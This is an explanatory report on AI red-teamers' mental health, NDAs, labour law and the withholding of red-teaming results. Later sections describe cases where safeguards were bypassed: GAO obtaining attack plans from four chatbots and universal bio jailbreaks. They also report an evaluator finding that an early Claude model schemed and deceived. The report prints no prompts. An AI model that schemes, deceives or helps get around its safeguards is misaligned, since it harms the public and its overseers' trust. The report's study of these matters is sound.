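Spence and colleagues surveyed 188 moderators. As Pendse and colleagues summarise the results, 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed. However, *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 survey led by Spence covered 167 moderators and found a clinical level of distress in 53% of them. The two summaries may use different cut-offs or count different people. Neither percentage is safe to quote as the rate among moderators, but either would mean that distress was very common.

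Gauthier and colleagues used more specific psychiatric tests. They studied 166 moderators who worked for contractors abroad, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the US, some of them moderators and the others in less disturbing jobs, such as data labelling. In each sample, about 26% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In the US group, moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is very uncertain because the group was so small.

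These rates don't apply directly to red-teamers. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, whereas most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Red-teamers also choose their next prompt, so they have some idea of what is coming, while a moderator may open a video with no warning. Moderators find media with sound especially hard to bear, and much red-teaming involves only text. But a red-teamer asked for the material and may feel responsible for it, whereas a moderator can blame the person who posted it. Guilt could therefore be more common among red-teamers, even if PTSD is less so.

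Gauthier and colleagues found that content moderators who thought their workplace took well-being less seriously were more depressed, and stress that the amount of disturbing content alone doesn't determine the risk. If support and workplace culture affect moderators' health, they probably affect red-teamers' health too. Confidentiality could then harm red-teamers by cutting them off from support, even though it doesn't make the content more disturbing.

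### Talking to other testers

Selinger and Leong write that NDAs cut testers off from one another. A friend who red-teams for another company would understand at once why an afternoon of pretending to be a child abuser was so unpleasant, but the NDA bars the tester from discussing it with that friend.

A second study by Spence and colleagues suggests why this could matter. Moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed. So were those who had mental health services available, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. This doesn't prove that colleagues help more than therapists do. People often seek therapy because they feel terrible, which can make a helpful service look useless in a survey. People who feel terrible may also avoid their colleagues, which could explain some of the link between conversation and lower distress.

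Interviews make it more plausible that talking helps. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that group therapy was valuable because the others turned out to be having the same experiences. Another content worker went for regular walks with colleagues to check in and vent. Workers may also prefer to talk to each other because they don't want to burden their families. One compared the effect on loved ones to second-hand smoke.

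But the colleagues in these examples mostly worked for the same employer, and an NDA doesn't normally stop people on the same project from talking to each other. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, for example, could talk among themselves. An employee with a friendly team may therefore lose little by signing. A contractor who works alone at home may have nobody else covered by the agreement to talk to, and a bounty hunter whose terms forbid naming other participants can't easily bring a new person into the conversation.

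The loss also depends on how much detail a useful conversation requires. A tester whose NDA doesn't cover feelings could tell a friend at another company that she had felt ashamed all week, without describing the prompt that worked. She might still stay silent if she wasn't sure what the NDA covered. Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teamers have formed informal communities on social networks, where they share strategies and might also support each other. Testers with strict NDAs can presumably share much less there than outsiders who never signed one.

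Gauthier and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of silence by asking moderators how many people they had told at least something about their job. Their summary lists negative thoughts, ongoing stress and coping by avoidance as the factors that consistently predicted worse PTSD and depression, but not the number of people told. That counts slightly against the idea that silence is a major cause of harm, but a person can tell 20 friends that she is a moderator without mentioning what distresses her about the work. The number also doesn't distinguish moderators who chose not to talk from those who thought they weren't allowed to.

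### Hesitating to see a therapist

An NDA might also make a tester afraid to speak openly in therapy. OpenAI's 2025 bounty terms, for example, made the model's answers confidential. On a literal reading, a tester who told her therapist about an upsetting answer would be disclosing confidential information. That bounty concerned biological weapons, and testing for those probably produces fewer disturbing scenes than testing for violence or child abuse. The exact terms for those other tests are mostly unknown.

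Moderators often avoid therapists too, but the reasons they give have little to do with NDAs. According to Pendse and colleagues, some feared their stories would traumatise the therapist, others feared a counsellor would report them to their employer, and some wanted to leave work at work.

NDAs could make the second fear harder to escape. Talking to a counsellor whom the company provides is less likely to break the agreement, but the tester may not trust that person to keep quiet. An independent therapist has no ties to the employer, but isn't covered by the agreement, so talking to them about the work could break it. This is plausible, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pendse and colleagues report a red-teamer who avoided therapy for this reason.

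All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional support. About 72% had used it, compared with five of the nine red-teamers, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. There are also simpler explanations in the interviews. One red-teamer did not feel affected badly enough to use the support, and another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning people employed through outside firms. Others did the work only occasionally.

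Low use of therapy is poor evidence that red-teamers are well. The organisers of the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it, for reasons such as stigma or not knowing it is available. Because low use can have these other causes, it also doesn't show that an NDA has deterred people from seeking therapy.

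### Recognition and news of results

A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that people notice safety work only when something goes wrong. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a tester who finds a serious flaw may be unable to put it on her CV or explain to her friends why her job matters. Public credit could also ease guilt. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators who got little recognition and could not speak publicly began to feel that being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them.

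Both the workshop participants and the interviewees in Zhang and colleagues' study complained about a lack of appreciation, but much of the disrespect they met came from ignorance about the job. One content worker recalled being told that the job sounded great because it meant looking at porn all day. Red-teamers can correct such ignorance without publishing vulnerabilities. In a 2024 DEF CON talk, four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams" because of the subjects they deal with. Anthropic's bounty participants are also allowed to say that they took part.

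Knowing that a finding helped may matter even more than public praise. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators said they felt most motivated when they knew they had helped save a child or prevent a suicide. They seldom found out, because police investigations were sensitive. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' workshops agreed strongly that they lacked this kind of closure.

Red-teamers can have the same problem, like the auditing expert mentioned earlier who never learned whether his team's prompts had improved the safety filters. But a tester's NDA doesn't prevent the developer from telling her what happened. If anything, it makes telling her safer, since she has already promised to keep the answer secret. Developers are at fault for telling their testers too little, and releasing testers from their NDAs would not by itself fix that. Publication might help indirectly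 if the developer had to announce which flaws it had repaired.

### Organising for better conditions

Workers who want shorter shifts or better health insurance usually need to compare conditions and complain together. Gillespie and colleagues say NDAs have historically stopped workers from speaking up about how employers treat them. Psychological harm is also hard for outsiders to see. Factory fires have led to safety laws because the deaths were public, but Pendse and colleagues doubt that psychological injuries will ever attract similar attention.

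The best-documented case concerns content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsourcing firms required the moderators to sign particularly restrictive NDAs without giving them a copy. The researchers, five of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, used European data-protection law to recover the documents. The law gives people a right to the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can apply to workers in Africa if their employer sends that data to or from the European Union.

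A worker without a copy of her NDA can't check whether it covers only users' data and company secrets or also her working hours. If she expects to lose her job for a mistake, her safest course is to say nothing, so the NDA may silence her even on subjects it doesn't mention. Tighanimine and colleagues also suspect that NDAs help technology companies avoid responsibility for conditions at their subcontractors.

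The moderators still formed a union, so restrictive NDAs don't make organising impossible. Tighanimine and colleagues attribute the union's limited success partly to short contracts and partly to outsourcing firms caring less about their public image than technology companies do. Contract red-teamers also have short contracts, and they may find it harder to organise than moderators in one office because many work remotely on separate projects and don't know who else is doing the job. As mentioned earlier, NDAs also discouraged some of Singh and colleagues' interviewees from public advocacy.

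Secrecy also affects people who haven't started the work yet. Several participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted clearer warnings about the content they would see and how it might affect them. One complained that their team's current job advert was absurdly vague. Former testers could give applicants a realistic picture, but only if they feel free to talk. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), by some of the same researchers, examines how to disclose such risks to crowd workers. A company can give these warnings without revealing any vulnerabilities, so an NDA doesn't justify a vague advert.

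### Testing whether the NDA is to blame

None of these studies compares red-teamers who signed an NDA with similar ones who did not, so it is hard to know how much of a tester's distress comes from the agreement and how much from the material, the insecure job or a bad manager.

Comparing testers who have NDAs with those who don't would not be enough to tell whether NDAs affect distress. Developers are likely to ask for stricter secrecy when the material is more dangerous or the model is unreleased, so testers with NDAs may do different work. They may also be professionals who spend more hours on it than volunteers do. These differences, rather than the NDA, might explain why they were more distressed, while better pay or more experience might explain why they were less so.

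Confidentiality has also made the research difficult. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, describe red teaming as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements" and knew of few if any studies of it. For *AURA*, the researchers urged participants not to name their employers and collected no data about them. This protected people who might have got into trouble for taking part, but it prevented anyone from matching the answers to the terms of particular contracts.

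A developer could run a much better test by giving all its testers the same kinds of tasks and letting a randomly chosen half discuss their experiences with testers at other companies, while everyone kept the prompts and answers secret. If those free to talk felt better after a few months, the restriction would be a likely cause of harm. If there was no difference, developers would do better to focus on shorter sessions or steadier jobs.

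Until someone does this, the case that NDAs harm mental health rests mainly on a few first-hand accounts and on what seems to help moderators. The case is strongest for people who work alone, because they have no colleagues covered by the same NDA to talk to. It is weakest for testers not hearing about the results of their work, because the developer could share those under the NDA. This evidence would be a weak basis for publishing a working biological-weapons jailbreak, but it is enough to count against forbidding testers to say that the work has made them ill.

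## Supporting red-teamers without revealing vulnerabilities

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers at different companies could meet to discuss how the work makes them feel, since NDAs typically cover exploits and vulnerabilities but may not cover emotions. Whether this is safe for the testers depends on the wording of their contracts and on how much they have to explain about their work before a listener can help.

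The NDA for OpenAI's earlier biology bounties covered "communications" as well as findings. Suppose a tester under those terms emailed the company to say that she was having nightmares and wanted a week off. On a literal reading, she couldn't show that email to her doctor. She could describe her distress, but she couldn't prove that she had asked for help. Anthropic's bounty terms are broader and, read literally, might even forbid a tester from saying "this project made me ill".

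### One bad week under two NDAs

A tester who wants to talk about a bad week might be bound by a narrow or a broad NDA. The narrow one would cover working attacks, the model's exact answers and details of unreleased models, while the broad one would cover all information related to the project. Neither makes an exception for health care. In this example, "Heron" is an invented name for a model due out in March.

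| What she wants to say | Colleague on the project | Therapist, tester elsewhere or journalist: narrow NDA | The same people: broad NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've slept badly and I feel ashamed." | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not that the project caused it |
| "I spent four days pretending to recruit for an extremist group." | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| "It was for Heron." | Yes | Not before March | No |
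| "It wrote a speech about people like my neighbours, and I keep hearing it." | Yes | Perhaps in outline | No |
| "This is the prompt that worked." | Yes | No | No |

The therapist, the tester at another company and the journalist share a column because an NDA without exceptions treats them all as outsiders. But they pose very different security risks. A therapist has a professional duty to keep secrets, a tester at another company may work for a competitor, and a journalist may publish what she hears.

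Only the last sentence would give an attacker a method, and people can comfort her without hearing the prompt. The speech is harder to leave out, because a therapist can't help much with a memory the patient isn't allowed to describe, but an outline would usually be enough. If the model's answer had also included instructions for a weapon, she could leave them out.

### Help that stays inside the project

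Some kinds of support are possible under any NDA because they don't involve outsiders. Actors who play disturbing characters often debrief by talking through the role with others afterwards. They also "de-role" by doing something to remind themselves who they are apart from the character. Pendse and colleagues propose both for red-teamers. A team would discuss which attacks worked and how it felt to succeed with them, so that a tester who is ashamed of being good at playing an abuser can learn that her colleagues feel the same way.

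Actors benefit from a separate room for this. For remote workers, Pendse and colleagues suggest using one chat application for red-teaming and another for ordinary conversation, or a separate username that the tester can log out of at the end of the day.

Debriefing can fail if the person who assigns work is listening. Gillespie and colleagues warn that checking on red-teamers' well-being can become a form of workplace surveillance, and that very bad results increase the employer's legal risk. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to ask, or testers might prefer not to answer. Debriefings would probably work better if an experienced tester with no say over pay ran them and nobody took minutes.

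Other methods don't require talking at all. Pendse and colleagues think private journaling may suit some testers better than a counsellor who knows nothing about the job. They also describe a routine for journalists who work with traumatic images. Each journalist lists her usual signs of stress, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick, and looks at fewer images when they appear. A red-teamer could do the same, but only if her employer lets her stop.

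Managers can also give each tester a variety of projects. This idea comes from research on social workers, who can lose their capacity for compassion when they do rote work and see little effect from it. There is little direct evidence that any of these methods helps red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues borrow them from other occupations, and Gillespie and colleagues call for rigorous studies of what works. But the methods are cheap and reveal no vulnerabilities, so developers have little reason to wait for those studies before adopting them.

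### Talking to testers at other companies

Contractors and bounty hunters who work alone have no team to debrief with, so Pendse and colleagues suggest group chats on an independent messaging platform, where people from several companies could talk about how the work affects them.

Testers would have to decide whether each message only describes their feelings or also reveals a finding. Competitors might also learn something from messages that seem harmless. If three testers from one company all mentioned a horrible week of faking people's voices, a reader could guess what kind of product the company was planning to release.

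A group could agree to leave out model names, dates, prompts and quotations from the model's answers. Members with narrow NDAs would then probably be safe, but those with broad NDAs would still need permission. A developer could give it in one sentence saying that testers may discuss their own reactions and the general type of material with anyone. The developer could make a temporary exception for types of material that would reveal an unreleased product.

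Pendse and colleagues also propose paying current and former content moderators to act as peer supporters. If these supporters signed the same NDA as the tester, she could tell them about both the speech and her shame. They would know from experience how such material affects people, though testers might trust them less if the developer paid them.

### Therapists who can hear the details

Some companies offer employee assistance programmes, which typically provide counselling at the employer's expense. Gillespie and colleagues note that demanding performance targets and insecure jobs can make workers feel unable to use these programmes. Pendse and colleagues recommend telling workers exactly what stays confidential and keeping counsellors clearly separate from the employer, but that separation makes the counsellors outsiders under the NDA.

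People who do classified government work have a more serious version of this problem, because revealing a secret to a therapist without clearance can be a crime. The US Air Force has placed psychologists and chaplains with high-level clearances in some of its drone units, so crews can talk to them about what they have seen on missions. However, the psychologists belong to the same organisation that decides whether crew members keep flying.

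AI developers can avoid much of that conflict because their secrets don't usually require a government clearance. A developer could ask an outside therapy practice to sign the NDA, then pay for sessions without learning who attended. The main drawback is that a tester who already has a therapist would have to start again with a new one or bring her own into the arrangement.

It would be simpler to write an exception into the NDA, which could let a tester tell a licensed health professional anything relevant to her care except details that would let someone repeat an attack or build a weapon. The developer would be taking a small risk, since criminals sometimes steal medical records, including therapists' notes, but notes that contain no method would be of little use to an attacker. The exception should also cover the tester's own emails about her health, so that an NDA restricting "communications"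 doesn't prevent her from sharing them with her doctor.

A health-care exception would not cover conversations with a partner or friend, and Gillespie and colleagues think support from family, friends and people in similar jobs may be one of the most effective protections. Letting testers discuss their own reactions with anyone would therefore probably help more of them than an exception for therapists alone, but testers who need treatment should have both.

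### A professional body and reports on results

Pendse and colleagues would like red-teamers to have an organisation similar to SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. It could bargain for paid time to debrief, set standards that apply at every company, and hold conferences where people discuss the job as far as their NDAs allow.

Actors, like many red-teamers, move from one short job to another, but they can get health insurance through their union, SAG-AFTRA. Pendse and colleagues report that actors can qualify by earning about $27,540 or by working more than 106 days, which need not be consecutive. A similar scheme could cover red-teamers whose contracts are each too short to bring benefits. It would need enough members and some companies willing to pay in, and many red-teamers may not do the work for long enough to join.

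A professional body could also negotiate a standard NDA with the permissions described above. A tester could rely on this much more easily than on her own interpretation of a different contract for each project.

Testers also want to know whether their work made a difference. Pendse and colleagues recommend regular reports on the safety features that resulted from red-teaming. In such a report, Heron's developer might tell the tester with the bad week that it had reproduced her finding, changed a filter and found that her prompt no longer worked. It wouldn't need to explain how the filter works.

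Such reports have their own problems. Several testers may have contributed to one fix, and a short-term contractor may have left before it is ready. An honest report will sometimes say that the developer decided to do nothing, which could discourage the tester. Even so, Pendse and colleagues' other suggestion, that companies train red-teamers to see their work as "bearing witness" to possible harms, may sound hollow to someone who never hears whether anyone acted on her findings.

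### Why contractors and crowd workers often go without

Most of these remedies assume that the tester has a continuing employer, but contractors are often hired only for a project. Pendse and colleagues explain that short contracts let developers recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds, but also leave many testers without employer-sponsored mental health care. They mention a content moderator who could afford her psychiatrist only by asking permanent staff for the money.

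Gillespie and colleagues point out that crowd workers and volunteers get only the support that organisers choose to provide. That may be a content warning, the right to skip a topic or a reminder to take breaks. These can help during a task, but they do little for someone whose nightmares begin a week later. Offering consistent support is also difficult when a developer in one country hires a supplier in another, which passes the work to people in several more.

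Developers could deal with part of this by requiring suppliers to provide paid debriefing time and access to counselling, and by including the cost in the contract price. This might benefit developers too, because red-teaming depends on inventing new attacks, and Pendse and colleagues cite research in which lasting, uncontrollable stress reduced people's creativity. They don't claim to have shown that healthier red-teamers find more flaws, but a developer could test this fairly easily.

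### What US labour law lets employees say

Some US employees may be able to discuss their working conditions even if their NDA forbids it. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their jobs, with or without a union. In its guide *Concerted activity*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, gives examples such as talking with co-workers about working conditions and going with them to a government agency or the media. In one case described in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, two women lost their jobs soon after a local newspaper quoted them by name. The board ruled that their employer had broken the law.

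The board's 2023 decision in *Stericycle* is the most important ruling for broad NDAs. The human-resources association SHRM explains that a company's rule can break the law without mentioning labour rights if staff could reasonably read it as a warning not to use them. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it meets an important business need and that no narrower wording would do. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), the board presumes that such a rule is unlawful even when a harmless reading is equally reasonable.

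A developer could probably defend a ban on revealing jailbreaks under this test. It would have much more trouble defending a ban on revealing anything related to the work, because it could easily add an exception letting employees discuss their hours, pay and health. An employed tester and her colleagues could therefore probably tell a journalist that they got no time to recover after playing extremists, but they couldn't expect the same protection for handing over the prompts.

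The NLRA protects employees who act together, so it is less useful to a tester who only wants to talk about her own distress. It probably doesn't cover a private session with a therapist, but it might cover a group chat with testers at other companies. *NLRB Finds Discussions With Employees Of Another Employer Can Constitute Protected Activity*, from the law firm McNees Wallace & Nurick, describes a case in which the NLRB protected a worker's electronic messages to another company's employees. The board treated those messages as union activity, so testers planning to ask for shorter sessions would have a stronger claim than testers only talking about their nightmares.

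These protections may soon shrink. In April 2026 the board unanimously found that Prime Communications had broken the law with severance agreements whose confidentiality terms were too broad (NLRB, 2026). But in August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which put the board in a position to reconsider union-friendly precedents, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported. Later that month the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, said in a memo that she wanted the board to overturn *Stericycle* and *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 ruling against overly broad secrecy terms in severance agreements. The memo left both rulings in force, and SHRM reported that regional offices were to keep applying existing law.

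The board's new majority reversed its first precedent in September, in a case about workers' outbursts rather than confidentiality. In October the board's prosecutors asked it to ease its scrutiny of rules that require secrecy during investigations, according to Law360's *Proposed NLRB Shift Could Allow More Secrecy In Probes*. If the board agreed, a company might find it easier to stop testers from discussing a complaint about their working conditions while the company investigated it.

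The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) doesn't cover independent contractors, according to the US government guide *Who Can Form and Join a Union*, so most bounty hunters and many contract red-teamers can't rely on it. A professional body could advise them and arrange insurance, but the NLRA wouldn't require developers to bargain with it.

A tester whom a company wrongly calls a contractor may still have an employee's rights, because those rights depend on the actual working relationship. She might have to win a case to prove it, though, and the company risks little by using the wrong label. The NLRB announced in *Misclassifying Workers as Independent Contractors Does Not Violate the Act* that misclassification is not a separate violation.

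Someone employed by a US data-labour supplier has rights against the supplier, but the developer may have set the secrecy rules. According to Redmond of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, a developer currently counts as a joint employer only if it has "substantial direct and immediate control" over essential terms of employment. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applied this standard in 2026 to doctors whom a company called Sound had supplied to the hospital operator PeaceHealth. According to the NLRB's summary, PeaceHealth's managers had taken part in an interview and the doctors needed hospital credentials, but this was not enough control over hiring. A developer that interviews a supplier's testers and makes them pass a security check might likewise avoid responsibility as a joint employer.

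Employed red-teamers may be able to speak up for the contractors they work alongside. *Group Activity to Aid Nonemployees Can Be Protected* (Shepherd, 2023) reported that the board had restored protection for employees who advocate for independent contractors and interns. A developer's employees could therefore ask for contractors to have the same counselling and freedom to discuss their health as they do, at less legal risk than the contractors would face if they made the request.

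## What the public and regulators can learn

US labour law may protect a tester who complains about her hours, but it gives her no right to publish a flaw she found. Whether anyone outside the company hears about it depends first on her managers and then on what the developer chooses to publish. Governments that test the same models could disclose such flaws themselves, but they also withhold results.

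### What happens to a report inside the company

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. The interviewees included employees of technology companies, testers at outsourcing firms and university researchers.

One tester at an outsourcing firm worked on software that used AI to predict the weather. His team first got it to invent weather disasters, which amused the managers so much that they considered using them as publicity on social media. Then the testers got into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that fed it data. The defence team could not fix this flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. Another outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the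 defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

Timing partly explains these reactions. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date. Testers also have little power to insist on changes. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

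Regulation did not always help. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety. She reasoned that regulators would pursue only the worst offender, while the safest company would lose customers. Other testers worked from official lists of sensitive words, in one case four or five thousand, and checked whether the model would repeat any. A regulator who receives a good result learns that the model avoids those words, but little about its other flaws.

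University researchers were more open. Two said that researchers like them often reported findings directly to the models' regulators, which people in industry largely avoided.

These interviews show that managers sometimes suppress findings, but not how often. The sample was small, the researchers found some participants through other participants, and more than half had red-teamed for less than a year. Companies elsewhere may also behave differently. An NDA can make the managers' reactions harder to discover, though it didn't cause them. If a manager ignores a report, the tester who wrote it may be the only other person who knows enough to object.

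### What a system card adds

The public hears about red-teaming results mainly through system cards. Two from 2025 show how much the level of detail can depend on the type of flaw.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that an independent evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against deploying an early version of the model, even inside the company. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic included examples of the behaviour and wrote that it had largely dealt with the problem before release. But Apollo's warning applied to the early version, so readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests to know whether the released model was better.

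In July 2025 OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks that bypassed the safeguards against biological misuse, but it did not publish the prompts. Withholding them was sensible, though it left readers unable to test whether OpenAI's fixes blocked slightly different attacks.

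The institute could check much more than a reader of the card could. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave UK and US government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifier system that guards against jailbreaks.

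This is a reasonable division of labour if the government's testers tell the public whether the developer's account is accurate. They could do this without publishing any prompts, for instance by confirming that they had retested the fixes and reporting how many still failed. A system card can't replace that confirmation, because the company selling the model decides what goes into the card.

### Results that governments kept to themselves

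In October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised an exercise in which several dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. Wired reported in August 2025 that the participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not publish it.

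People familiar with the matter told Wired that this was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. They spoke anonymously, so their explanation is hard to confirm. If they are right, NIST withheld the document for political reasons, not to keep information from attackers. Some of the contents were plainly harmless. For example, the participants found that some risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vaguely defined to use. Publishing that finding could have helped companies that follow the guidance without helping criminals.

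The US government has since expanded its testing but published less about it. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, report that the administration extended a programme giving government scientists access to unreleased models to those three companies. But according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), in June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that does the testing to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November the body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House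 office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Even the rules for testing are secret. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* that developers would take part voluntarily. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them.

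Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the documents. In September the government handed over 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) said the records revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

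There are good reasons to hide some of this material, such as any test questions or a list of the government's worries that might guide attackers. Those reasons don't apply to how long a review takes, who conducts it or what happens when a model fails. Secrecy about them also favours companies that have already seen the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that large companies had read it while most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published.

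### A public finding without a public method

On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of secret tests on four chatbots but withheld the methods. The news agency AP described the findings the same day in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The requests initially triggered refusals or other safeguards in all four. With each system, investigators got around the safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO called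 the techniques common but did not name them.

GAO investigators checked the plans by visiting suggested locations and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander. They found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

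The report labels the chatbots A to D, so readers can't match the results to companies' products. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains that GAO redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse. Naming the weakest chatbot would have shown attackers where to start, as would a separate weapons grade for each model in the MLCommons benchmark. But without the names, customers can't use the report to choose the safest product.

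GAO also tested each chatbot only once. If all four were equally easy to defeat and a tester as determined as GAO's succeeded 47% of the time, the chance of succeeding against all four would be about 5% (0.47⁴). The true rate was therefore probably higher than 47%, and the results are fairly good evidence that determined people could often get such plans out of leading chatbots in the spring of 2026. They are poor evidence about any single chatbot, because even one that failed only one time in five could easily have failed its only test.

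The companies' replies show what happens when others can't repeat a test:

- Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously and accepted that someone persistent enough can make a chatbot produce harmful material, but said it could not verify GAO's results, according to Mascaro.
- Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.
- OpenAI had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and counted three that fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports from its letter.

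OpenAI's figure of under 1% seems much more reassuring than GAO's. Both figures can be right, because an attacker may need only a few bad answers, and answers that look acceptable individually can add up to a plan. The public can't tell which explanation applies without seeing the conversations. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but Anthropic evidently did not receive enough information to verify them.

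Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* lists what a third party would need to repeat such a test, including the prompts, the model version, its settings and the scoring rules. It also recommends running the test many times and comparing the results with what the same person could find through a search engine. GAO's summary of its findings gives no such comparison, so readers can't tell whether the plan GAO obtained needed the chatbot or could have been assembled by anyone from public websites in an afternoon, which would be much less worrying.

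GAO was still right not to print its prompts. It could have given the complete method to a second testing organisation, which could have run the test 20 times on each current model and published only the success rates. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the study, will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans early hearings on AI risks. Her committee could ask for this repeat test and question the companies privately about the details.

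### The dispute over OpenAI's employee agreements

Someone who knows that a developer has played down a flaw could also report this to the authorities. OpenAI's agreements with its own staff made such reporting a public issue in 2024.

That May, Vox reported that employees who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the ban on criticism, though they still had to protect its confidential information.

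In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies have real trade secrets. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

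In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower rewards offered by law. An SEC rule forbids anyone from hindering a person's report to the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing an NDA. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such reports.

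The dispute was about employees, and mostly about criticism of the company, so it reveals little about the NDAs that outside red-teamers sign. But it showed that a company could keep restrictive terms in place for years without the public knowing, because the terms were confidential. It also led legislators to ask what an NDA should be allowed to prevent.

### Whom a red-teamer may tell

As of December 2026 the answer depends on where the red-teamer works, who employs her and whether the problem she has found is illegal.

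California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest to a law written for red-teamers. It protects employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most in-house red-teamers. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and may not punish them for reporting it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. A biological-weapons jailbreak that the developer ignored might qualify, but a chatbot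 that often got drug doses wrong probably wouldn't, because even if it hurt many people, it would do so in separate incidents.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. Contract testers would benefit just as much from this, since many of them never hear what happened to their findings. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but the final one does not. A tester employed by a data-labour supplier therefore has no protection under SB 53, even if she finds the same flaw as an employee who does.

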